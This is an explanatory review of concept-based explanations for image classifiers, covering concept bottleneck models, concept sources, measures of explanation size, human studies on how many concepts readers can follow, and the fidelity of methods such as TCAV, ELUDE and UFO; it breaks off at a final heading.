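# Concept-based explanations that use only a few concepts

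## What a concept-based explanation is and how its size is counted

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties that people recognise and can name, such as "striped", "has a red bill" or "bed". Each property used this way is called a concept. The explanation of a prediction is usually a list of concepts, each with a number for how strongly it counted for or against the answer. The field is young, and most of the work concerns image classifiers, though researchers have also built such explanations for text models and image generators. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of the field's fastest-growing branch, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) counted 2 papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

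The older alternative is the heatmap, which colours the pixels of an image according to how much they mattered to the prediction. A heatmap of a bird photograph might be brightest over the head, but this doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the colour of the bill, its shape or a stripe above the eye. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna et al., 2023) describes this as the difference between which part of an image a network uses and what it recognises there. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) points out that people understand pictures through strokes and larger features rather than pixels. It adds that the number of concepts should be small so that a person can digest the explanation, a condition many later methods have not met.

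### Explaining a finished model: the bedroom example

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model's behaviour from outside, without changing the model. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain a classifier this way that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ran it on a second set of photographs, in which people had already labelled the objects, and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to predict the classifier's answer from the object labels alone. A penalty on the weights favoured explanations with fewer concepts.

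The explanation of the answer "bedroom" has 37 concepts. "Bed" has the largest weight, at +4.2, followed by "coffee table" (−1.5), "sky" (+1.3), "sofa" (−1.3) and "drinking glass" (−1.0). The rest include "ottoman", "tray" and "chandelier", down to "flower" (−0.1). Only 14 of the 37 concepts count in favour of a bedroom when present, and the other 23 count against it.

To apply the explanation to a photograph, a reader adds up the weights of the objects in it. A room with a bed, a windowpane, a curtain, a carpet, a wall and a ceiling scores 4.2 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 4.8, before any constant term. Checking this result means looking for 37 objects, and most of the people Ramaswamy and colleagues asked preferred explanations with at most 32. Looking only for the objects with the largest weights doesn't help much, because the five largest weights make up only 9.3 of the total of 23.2,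 or 40%, ignoring signs.

### Building the concepts into the model

The other family of methods changes the model itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the family its name. A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of concepts and then predicts its output from those scores alone. One of the paper's models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that score and the model will compute a new grade.

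Post-hoc explanations don't offer this kind of control, and they can fail if the model never learned the concepts. Koh and colleagues predicted bird attributes from the internal features of an ordinary classifier and got 9.3% of them wrong, compared with about 3% for their bottleneck models.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, set out the form that is now usual. With simplified letters, it has three steps:

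1. The backbone, a trained network, turns the input *x* into a list of numerical features, *z* = φ(*x*).
2. A concept layer turns the features into one score per concept, *c* = *Az*.
3. The final layer turns the concept scores into one score per class, *s* = *Wc* + *b*, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

*A* and *W* are tables of weights, and *b* holds a constant for each class. The last step can be nonlinear (Koh and colleagues used a small neural network there in their knee model). A linear step is convenient because a concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight, and the contributions plus the constant add up exactly to the class score.

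This example applies an invented model with three concepts and two classes to one photograph. A negative score means the concept is weaker in this photograph than in the average training image.

| Concept | Score | Weight for "tern" | Contribution to "tern" | Weight for "gull" | Contribution to "gull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red bill | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| white belly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
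| yellow legs | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| constant | | | 0.1 | | 0.2 |
| Class score | | | 3.2 | | 0.4 |

The model answers "tern", almost entirely because of the red bill. Suppose a birdwatcher sees that the bill is not red and changes the score for "red bill" from 2.0 to −1.0. The score for "tern" drops to −1.3 and the score for "gull" to −1.1, so the model now answers "gull".

This makes only the second half of the model readable. An ordinary neural network still computes the "red bill" score from the pixels, and the score may carry information that its name does not suggest, a fault researchers call leakage.

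Several papers describe "post-hoc concept bottleneck models", in which the designer keeps a trained backbone and adds a concept layer and a new final layer. Despite the "post-hoc" in their name, these models belong with the bottlenecks, because they make their own predictions, which can differ from those of the original classifier. A post-hoc explanation in the strict sense makes no predictions that anyone acts on.

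### Where the concepts come from

Concepts first came from human labelling. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) merged several labelled image collections into one, Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to whole scenes. Its method, NetDissect, attaches these labels to single units inside a network. For example, a unit gets the label "bed" if the regions where it responds most strongly overlap well enough with the regions that people marked as beds. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) explains predictions instead of units. Its method, IBD, uses the 660 object and part concepts in Broden that have at least ten example images.

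For birds, Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species that has become the standard test for bottleneck models. CUB came with 312 attributes, and one annotator per photograph had marked each as present or absent. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave every photograph of that species the same labels and dropped the attributes that then occurred in too few species. This removes noise, but it also labels a bird's legs as black when the photograph doesn't show them. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species-wide labels agree with the annotators' marks on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model can therefore score very well on CUB's concepts by recognising the species and assigning that species' labels.

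Human labels are expensive and most datasets have none, so in 2022 researchers began using language models to write the concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things that commonly appear around it and the broader categories it falls under. They then removed long phrases, near-duplicates and concepts too similar to a class name.

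Both methods use CLIP to find out which images show a concept. CLIP places images and texts in one common space, so that a photograph of a striped animal lies near the word "striped". The closeness of the two serves as a concept score and requires no labelled examples. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, feed these scores directly into the final layer, so their method needs CLIP as its backbone. Oikarinen and colleagues use the scores only as a training target for the concept layer, so their method works with any backbone. Both methods depend on the quality of the concept list. The language model that proposes the concepts has no access to the images and sometimes suggests things that no image can show, such as "loud music", which Srivastava and colleagues found among the label-free concepts.

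The third source reverses the order, so concepts are first found among what the backbone already represents and then named. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to approximate the backbone's features by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder computes an activation *h* for each entry and sets negative values to zero. A decoder multiplies each activation by its entry's own vector and sums the results to get a reconstruction *ẑ* of the features. Training minimises ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activation, which keeps most entries at zero for any one image.

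The entries come without names. Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, name each one with the text whose CLIP vector is closest to it. The method in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) shows a multimodal language model the highest-scoring images for an entry and asks it to summarise what they share. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, also ask a language model for a name, but they treat its answer as a guess. They have the model label up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing or not showing the concept, and train a new concept layer on those labels. This seems more careful, because a name that fits the few highest-scoring images may not fit the rest.

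De Santis and colleagues ended up with 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for ISIC 2018 and 2,648 for ImageNet. ISIC 2018 has roughly 10,000 training images of pigmented skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes. ImageNet, the field's general-purpose benchmark, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Counting concepts

All of these totals are vocabulary sizes, meaning the number of concepts available to the whole model or explanation. They are a poor guide to how much anyone has to read. The label-free model for ImageNet has a vocabulary of 4,505 concepts, but Oikarinen and colleagues tuned its final layer so that each class has only 25 to 35 non-zero weights, less than 1% of the possible number. The model therefore uses up to 4,505 concepts overall but only about 30 for each class, and either number could be reported as its size.

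The smaller figure is the number of concepts per class. Srivastava and colleagues turned it into a standard measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the number of non-zero weights in the final layer for each class, averaged over the classes. In the bird example, "tern" has two and "gull" has three, so the NEC is 2.5. NEC depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image.

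The number of concepts active on a single input can be much smaller. In the bedroom example, the class has 37 concepts, and the room described above contains six of them. De Santis and colleagues argue for restricting the number active on each input. Some ImageNet photographs of pineapples show them peeled and others show them growing in a field, so the class needs many concepts, while any single photograph needs only a few. A cap on NEC is also most restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes and an average of five concepts each, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts.

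A bottleneck model's concept scores are rarely exactly zero, so De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts it takes to cover most of a class score. They compute the absolute value of each concept's contribution to the class, then add these values from largest to smallest until they reach a set share of the total, usually 95%. The average count over all images and classes is the number of contributing concepts, or NCC. For the tern photograph, the red bill contributes 3.0 of the 3.1 units in the total for "tern", so one concept is enough for that class, while all three are required for "gull". The NCC for this image is therefore 2, compared with an NEC of 2.5. The average includes classes that the model did not predict, but De Santis and colleagues note that one can also compute it for the predicted class only.

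None of these numbers has to match the number of concepts a user sees. Software often displays the top five concepts and either lumps the rest together or omits them, and the rest can be large. For a photograph that a network classified as a topiary garden, Zhou, Sun and colleagues display seven concepts, from "hedge" at 21% down to "flower" at 3%. They also print the remainder that their concepts could not account for, 46%, though the list would look just as complete without it.

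Srivastava and colleagues measured how much such lists can leave out. They took four bottleneck models for CUB, deleted all but the five largest weights for each class and counted how many predictions changed. The share was 49% for the label-free model, 81% for the model from *Language in a Bottle* and 98% for LM4CV, a method whose final layer connects every class to every concept. It was 0.12% for their own model, as expected, since they had trained it to an average of five weights per class and there was almost nothing to delete. The test is somewhat rough because it keeps the largest weights for a class, whereas a display normally picks the largest contributions for one image. But if half or more of a model's predictions change when it is limited to five concepts per class, the other concepts had a large influence on its predictions.

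## How many concepts people can follow

The usual argument for limiting the number of concepts comes from memory research. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) mentions the psychologist George Miller's well-known claim that people can hold about seven items in mind, which suggests that explanations should respect a similar limit. The paper adds that only experiments with explanations can show how long is too long. Such experiments have to vary the size of the explanation, because comparing one explanation with none may show that it helps, but not whether a longer one would have helped less.

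### Seven items, or four

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, discussed several limits that all seemed to lie near seven. In some experiments, listeners heard a single tone and had to identify it from a known set. They never confused two or three tones, often made mistakes with five or more, and could reliably tell apart about six, however many were in the set. The results were similar for loudness (about five levels) and the saltiness of water (about four). In memory experiments, people heard a list read aloud at one item per second and could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable words.

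Miller warned that it would be "a fundamental mistake" to see a single limit behind both results. Identifying a tone is limited by the amount of information in the judgement, while memory is limited by the number of chunks, units a person has learned to treat as one thing. A colleague, Sidney Smith, practised turning groups of binary digits into single numbers until he could repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. At the end of the paper, Miller wrote that he suspected the repeated appearance of seven was only a coincidence.

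Nelson Cowan's later review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), put the memory limit at three to five chunks, lower than Miller's seven, which it described as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure this capacity, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*.

Neither number directly limits an explanation that stays on the screen, because the reader can look at it again. In *Regulating Memory Use* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 60 people copied a pattern of six tilted bars from one part of a screen to another. The original disappeared while they worked, but they could go back to it as often as they liked. On average they placed only 1.4 bars per look, or 1.6 when going back took more keystrokes. Each person's averages had practically no correlation with their score on a separate test of memory capacity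 (0.02 and −0.02).

People who can look again therefore seem to use much less of their memory than they could, and look back more often instead. If the same is true of explanations, a longer list will slow readers down long before it exceeds anyone's memory. Copying bars is easier than weighing evidence, though, and a reader who adds up contributions also has to remember a running total.

Miller also described an experiment closer to the task of checking concepts. Listeners heard tones that varied in eight ways and made a two-way choice about each of the eight. They could distinguish about 120 kinds of sound. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bed, a sofa and a lamp is likewise a series of yes-or-no judgements, so a limit of seven would not apply. But Miller concluded that people judge each attribute less accurately as more are added.

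### Longer rules and new terms

Lage and colleagues tested explanations made of rules instead of weighted concepts. They wrote the rules by hand, in a form that some machine-learning methods produce. A rule might give "dairy or vegetables" as the right food for a grumpy alien on a rainy day. They used aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. A parallel set of experiments used invented medicines for the aliens instead of meals.

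Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, and decided whether changing one condition would change the answer. The researchers kept only those who passed the practice questions and dropped a few who took more than five minutes on one question, leaving 52 to 70 people per experiment.

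One pair of experiments gave people 2, 5 or 10 lines of rules, and another gave them 1, 3 or 5 new terms. A new term is a combination of conditions that the explanation either names and defines once or writes out wherever it is needed. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, or eight to nine seconds from two lines to ten. Each extra new term added about six seconds, or about 24 from one term to five. The effect of new terms was statistically significant for both meals and medicines, but the effect of lines was significant for only one of them.

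Naming the combinations slowed people down. They took 8 to 13 seconds longer when they had to look up a definition than when the rule spelled out the whole combination, even though spelling it out made the rule longer. Lage and colleagues had expected names to make people faster.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed so that any extra difficulty would appear as extra time. In pilot studies, people under time pressure made many more mistakes. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), a closely related earlier study, also found slower answers and little change in accuracy. But adding lines slowed people down the most in that study, so it is uncertain whether length or new terms matter more in general.

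The experiments show no length, up to ten lines, at which people stop coping. They do suggest that the number of concepts only partly measures the effort of reading an explanation. "Bed" needs no definition, but a concept that a language model has named from the images that most activate a sparse autoencoder unit may need one. Five such concepts could take longer to read than the names of ten household objects, though Lage and colleagues did not test this.

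### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested people on weighted sums, which are closer to the explanations in the previous section. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, some people saw the weights and the rest saw only the model's prediction.

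Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features, and the two models' rounded predictions differed for only one apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their main hypotheses in advance.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a two-feature model with its weights estimated the model's predictions most accurately. Those who saw the eight-feature model with its weights were the least accurate, worse even than people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower house prices, produced the same order. The comparison that put the eight-feature group last was not among the registered hypotheses, but the result appeared in both experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

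This is fairly strong evidence that eight weights can be too many. However, people had to multiply each weight by a number, such as a floor area in square feet, and add the results. When concepts are either present or absent, people only have to add the weights, and software can do that for them.

The two-feature model had fewer advantages when people made their own estimates. Participants followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. Following either model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

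Seeing the model's weights made people worse at noticing its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The number of features seemed to make little difference, so a later experiment with 800 people used only the two-feature model, and seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting the price. When a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant.

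Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. Another experiment fits this account. Its 1,000 participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights were then no worse at correcting it than those who couldn't. If the account is right, shortening an explanation is not enough to prevent the problem, because two features were enough to cause it.

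### Preferring simple explanations

People may also want a short explanation because it seems better to them. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, ran four experiments in which the simpler explanation was the one with fewer causes, such as one disease rather than two to explain a patient's symptoms. People preferred the simpler explanation when everything else was equal. When probability favoured the more complex diagnosis, they accepted it only if it was about four times as probable as the simple one.

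Lombrozo concluded that people use simplicity to judge how probable an explanation is when they have no clear information about its probability. This can be reasonable with diseases. As Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) point out, people may assume that diseases are rare and that having one is therefore more likely than having two.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to a list of concepts. A classifier may well use both "bed" and "windowpane", which don't compete the way rival diagnoses do. A list that omits one of them may look more convincing, but it is no more likely to describe the classifier correctly.

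The preference for simple explanations also varies with how the causes work. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. The preference for the simple explanation was strongest when one or two causes could explain two independent effects. It was modest when the alternative was two causes that together produced a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. Concepts that add up to one class score most resemble the second case. A general preference for simplicity is therefore a weak argument for any particular limit on the number of concepts, and people's stated preferences should be checked against what they can do.

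### Eight, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured both, using explanations like the bedroom example. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Most knew little about machine learning, and their average rating of their own experience was 2.5 out of 5.

Each participant saw photographs of places, such as shops, towns and rooms in homes. Each photograph had a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts beside it, and the participant marked each concept as present or absent. The screen also showed explanations for four possible classes, and the software updated each class's score as the participant worked. The participant then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

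The number of concepts here is the vocabulary size, which is how many concepts a participant had to look for. The experiment used only photographs for which the explanation, applied to the correct object labels, gave the same answer as the model. A participant who marked every concept correctly would therefore have reached the model's answer.

Each group had 25 people, except the one that worked with 32 concepts, which had 50. Those 50 people saw five photographs each instead of ten because the full set had proved "too long and overwhelming", Ramaswamy and colleagues write in their appendix. At the median time of 46 seconds per photograph, ten would have taken nearly eight minutes.

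| Explanation | People | Photographs per person | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 10 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 10 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 5 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 10 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is recall, the share of the concepts in the photograph that people marked as present. It fell by 15 percentage points as the list grew from 8 to 32 concepts. People took longer in total but less time per concept, down from about 2.2 seconds to 1.4, so they may have become less careful.

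In the second part of the study, participants chose the explanation they preferred from versions with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. A bar chart showed how often each version matched the model's answer. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts (28%, 33% and 21%), while 12% chose 4 and 6% chose 64. One participant wrote "the lesser, the better", while another chose 32 because it was the most correct.

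### Is 32 an upper bound?

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. Their results clearly show that people take longer to go through long lists and miss more of what is on them, but the evidence for a limit of 32 is weak.

People's predictions should get worse if an explanation has too many concepts for them to use. Their accuracy stayed within two percentage points from 8 to 32 concepts. Thirty-two was the largest number tested, and also the largest that a sizeable minority said they wanted. No group worked with 64, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy would have dropped there.

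Extra concepts may still make people's predictions worse, even though the predictions looked stable. The standard deviations for prediction were between 22 and 30 percentage points. If they describe differences between participants, the comparison between 8 and 32 concepts has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the real effect could be anywhere from a drop of 12 points to a gain of 10. The fall in recall is probably real, because it is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 13 points.

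People recognised fewer concepts but the predictions stayed the same, possibly because the concepts they missed had small weights. In the bedroom example, missing the bed changes the score by 4.2, while missing the carpet changes it by only 0.2. If the concepts that people overlook in a long list are mostly like the carpet, the class with the highest score will usually remain the same. There were also only four classes to choose from, so a random guess would have been right 25% of the time, and a small error in the scores often wouldn't matter. With all 365 of the classifier's scenes to choose from, close scores would be more common and the same errors could cause more wrong predictions.

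Ramaswamy and colleagues also based the prediction figures on the concepts each participant marked, not on the participant's own final choice. A computer used those concepts to calculate scores for the four classes, and the class with the highest score counted as the participant's answer. The figures therefore measure whether people can supply the right inputs to the calculation, not whether they understand its 32 weights. In the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants had no such calculation done for them, and they had trouble with only eight features.

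The comparison with example images is uncertain for a similar reason. That group marked no concepts, so its 60.0% must come from people's direct guesses. It is also only 4.8 points below the 64.8% for eight concepts, well within the margin of error of about 15 points. One can safely conclude only that the concept explanations had no clear advantage, although they took longer to use.

Other parts of the design could have made long explanations look worse or better than they are. The concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues added to the longer lists may be smaller or harder to see, so some of the fall in recall could come from which concepts they added and not from how many. Recall also doesn't count the times people marked a concept that wasn't there, and a longer list gives them more chances to do so. And because the study used only photographs that the explanation got right, the main benefit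 of additional concepts, a closer match to the model, could not improve anyone's predictions.

The bar charts did show that benefit, which makes the stated preferences harder to interpret. One participant chose 16 concepts because the differences in correctness between the versions looked small. People who reason this way are judging whether the extra concepts are worth having, and they might choose 64 if the chart showed a large enough gain. If the preferences are still used as a guide to how many concepts to show, they suggest fewer than 32, since nearly three quarters of the participants chose 16 or fewer.

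The experiment's most important limitation for bottleneck models is that participants had to find every concept themselves. A bottleneck model supplies concept scores, and a user who trusts them only has to read the ones that contributed. The experiment is much closer to the work of a user who checks those scores against the image, as the birdwatcher did with the red bill. For that user, the relevant number is how many concepts they have to check for each input. If only five concepts mattered for each photograph, capping the whole vocabulary at 32 would restrict the model unnecessarily.

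Different readers may also have different limits. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect knowledge of machine learning to make little difference to recognising objects, but they think developers who are debugging a model may accept a longer explanation if it is more correct. Knowledge of the subject could matter more. Miller mentions musicians with absolute pitch, who can identify 50 or 60 tones while most people can identify about six, and telegraph operators, who learn to hear whole words instead of dots and dashes. Radiologists may take in several signs of arthritis at a glance, so a limit measured with household objects and paid online workers may be too low for them.

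## Explaining a trained model with a few concepts

A post-hoc explanation does not change the model, so the two are not guaranteed to agree. Shortening the list of concepts may also make the explanation account for much less of what the model does. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. The bedroom explanation is faithful to the extent that adding up the weights of the objects in a photograph gives the same answer as the classifier. Some popular methods provide no weights that can be added up to predict the model's output, so their fidelity is hard to check.

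### Testing one concept at a time

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. An analyst chooses a concept and a class, such as "striped" and "zebra", and TCAV estimates how often the concept pushes the model towards that class. It has five steps:

1. The analyst collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. Thirty images per concept were enough in one of Kim and colleagues' tests.
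2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations of one layer, *f*(*x*), which is a list of numbers for each image *x*.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector *v* at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, the analyst computes how fast the "zebra" score changes when the activations move a tiny step along *v*. This is *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*, where *h* turns the layer's activations into the class score.
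5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed the concept "dotted", which had a high score for zebras.

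They also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, some of which were wrong. A network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this. When 50 people tried to judge the same thing from heatmaps, they were right only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

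TCAV can show whether a model responds to a particular concept. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, it showed that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease also counted towards the grade "mild". The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and a doctor who saw the result wanted to reduce the weight the model gave these aneurysms.

Ranking concepts by TCAV score is much less informative, because the score depends only on the sign of each effect, not its size. Suppose a step towards "grass" raises the zebra score by 0.01 in every photograph, while an equal step towards "striped" raises it by 1 in 90% of them and lowers it slightly in the rest. "Grass" then gets a TCAV score of 1.0 and "striped" gets 0.9, although stripes matter far more.

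The scores also can't be added up to show how much of a decision the concepts explain together. Related concepts such as "brown hair" and "black hair" have overlapping vectors, so two high scores may reflect the same influence twice. Ten concepts could all score above 0.9 and still leave most of the decision unexplained, and a reader shown the top five couldn't tell this from their scores.

### Imitating the model with a short formula

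A small imitation of the model avoids this problem because it makes predictions of its own, which one can compare with the model's. The bedroom explanation is an imitation of this kind. For each photograph *xᵢ*, let *ŷᵢ* be the class the model chose and *a*(*xᵢ*) a list of ones and zeros for the objects that people marked as present or absent. Fitting the imitation means finding the weights *W* that minimise

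Σᵢ CE(*ŷᵢ*, *W a*(*xᵢ*)) + λ‖*W*‖₁.

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the weighted sums favour the model's choice. The second term, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty grows by λ for each unit of absolute weight, so a concept that would lower the cross-entropy by less than λ per unit gets a weight of exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer concepts in the explanation.

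*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how well such short formulas match a scene classifier. It used photographs from ADE20k, a collection with labelled objects, and the formulas could draw on 112 objects and parts that appeared often enough in the collection. A formula with only six of them (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) matched 95.7% of the classifier's answers about whether a scene was indoor or outdoor.

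They then had the classifier sort scenes into 16 categories, such as "workplace" and "home or hotel". The formula now used 29 concepts and matched only 46.2% of the classifier's answers. It matched 99% of the "home or hotel" answers but none of the answers in seven other categories. For indoor sports and leisure, the only concept with any weight was "sky", which counted against it. Indoor scenes generally lack sky, so this doesn't distinguish a gym from a museum.

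Part of the shortfall comes from the change of dataset. The classifier was trained on Places365, and its behaviour is hard to relearn from ADE20k photographs. When Ramaswamy and colleagues gave a linear model the classifier's internal features instead of object labels, it matched 97.7% of the two-way answers and 78.0% of the 16-way answers. Using object labels therefore lowered the match by about 2 percentage points in the two-way task and about 32 in the 16-way task.

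ELUDE fills this gap with a few unlabelled features, each a combination of the classifier's internal features. Four of them raised the match on the 16-way task to over 70%, and eight raised it to over 75%, close to the ceiling. Fairly few features were therefore enough to capture most of what the object labels missed. To interpret them, the researchers looked at the images that activated each feature most. For one feature, these images showed castle-like buildings. A reader who sees only the 29 named concepts would not know that these features exist.

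The labels were even less effective for imitating a concept bottleneck model. One of Koh and colleagues' bird models computes its answer from 112 attribute scores, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tried to imitate it using the true labels for the same attributes. They matched 29.4% of its answers, barely more than the 26.6% they matched for an ordinary classifier. Adding eight unlabelled features raised the match for the bottleneck model to over 80%. An explanation can therefore use exactly the model's concepts and still fail to reproduce its answers if the model's scores differ from the labels.

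### Fixing the number of concepts in advance

With an L1 penalty, getting the desired number of concepts requires trying several values of λ, and each class may end up with different concepts. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead sets a number of concepts, *K*, for the whole explanation. It uses 16 concepts for the indoor-outdoor task and 32 for two harder tasks, based on the paper's experiment on how many concepts people can handle.

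UFO learns two linear steps. One turns the model's internal features into concept scores, and the other turns those scores into an imitation of the model's output. Training minimises

λ₁ *L*(mimic) + λ₂ *L*(align),

where the first loss measures the distance from the model's output and the second measures the distance between the concept scores and the human labels. To get down to *K* concepts, UFO adds up each concept's squared weights over all classes and penalises the concepts with the smallest totals. The penalty grows during training until only *K* concepts have any weight.

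The user can choose whether the explanation should match all of the model's class scores or only its final answer. The user also chooses whether to express the concepts as unrestricted numbers, probabilities, or yes-or-no labels, which are the easiest to understand.

Explanations trained to match all the class scores were further from the model's output when they used yes-or-no labels than when they used unrestricted numbers. The average distance was 4.20 versus 0.93 in the indoor-outdoor task, 2.95 versus 1.26 with 16 categories, and 4.12 versus 2.20 with individual scenes such as "bedroom". Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as they become easier to understand.

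That claim is too general for the reported results. In the indoor-outdoor task, probabilities (6.79) did worse than yes-or-no labels, although they carry more detail. When the explanation had to match only the final answer, unrestricted numbers were further from the model's scores (15.08) than labels were (7.13). The experiment also kept the number of concepts fixed within each task, so it measures how much worse explanations get with simpler concepts, not with fewer concepts.

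Its most worrying result is that changing what UFO matches can change an explanation almost completely. With yes-or-no labels, the top three concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow when UFO matched all the scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it matched only the final answer. Both lists come from the same pool of concepts. Across the six versions of UFO, two explanations of the same class typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts, partly because the researchers removed overlapping concepts separately for each way of expressing them.

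### The labelled photographs also change the explanation

The imitation can only use concepts that someone has labelled, and it learns how they relate to the model's answers from a particular set of photographs. In the study that produced the bedroom example, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the L1 method to explain the same scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, another collection with labelled objects.

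| Classifier's answer | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

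The dog in the corn field probably reflects Pascal's photographs more than the classifier. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs but 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom photographs often show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A short list makes such differences more visible, because a few chance associations can fill most of it.

Other methods had the same weakness. NetDissect gave about half of 123 units in the network very different labels depending on the collection. For TCAV, the vectors from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08 across 32 concepts, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet each vector usually detected its concept well in its own collection. Two analysts using different collections could therefore both have a working detector for "box" but measure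 the model's response to almost unrelated directions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using photographs that resemble the model's training data. As a simple check, they suggest retraining the model's last layer to reproduce the model's original answers on the new photographs. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those answers on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k was the better choice for this classifier, though still a poor substitute for the original data.

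They also doubt that models use some of the concepts in their explanations. One explanation of "bathroom" listed toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect from a network's features than the bathroom itself. If a network detects bathrooms more reliably than showers, it may not be using showers to identify bathrooms. This argument isn't conclusive, because several weak clues can combine into a strong one, but it is a good reason not to treat a correlation between labels and answers as a description of the model's reasoning.

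### Asking whether the concepts are enough

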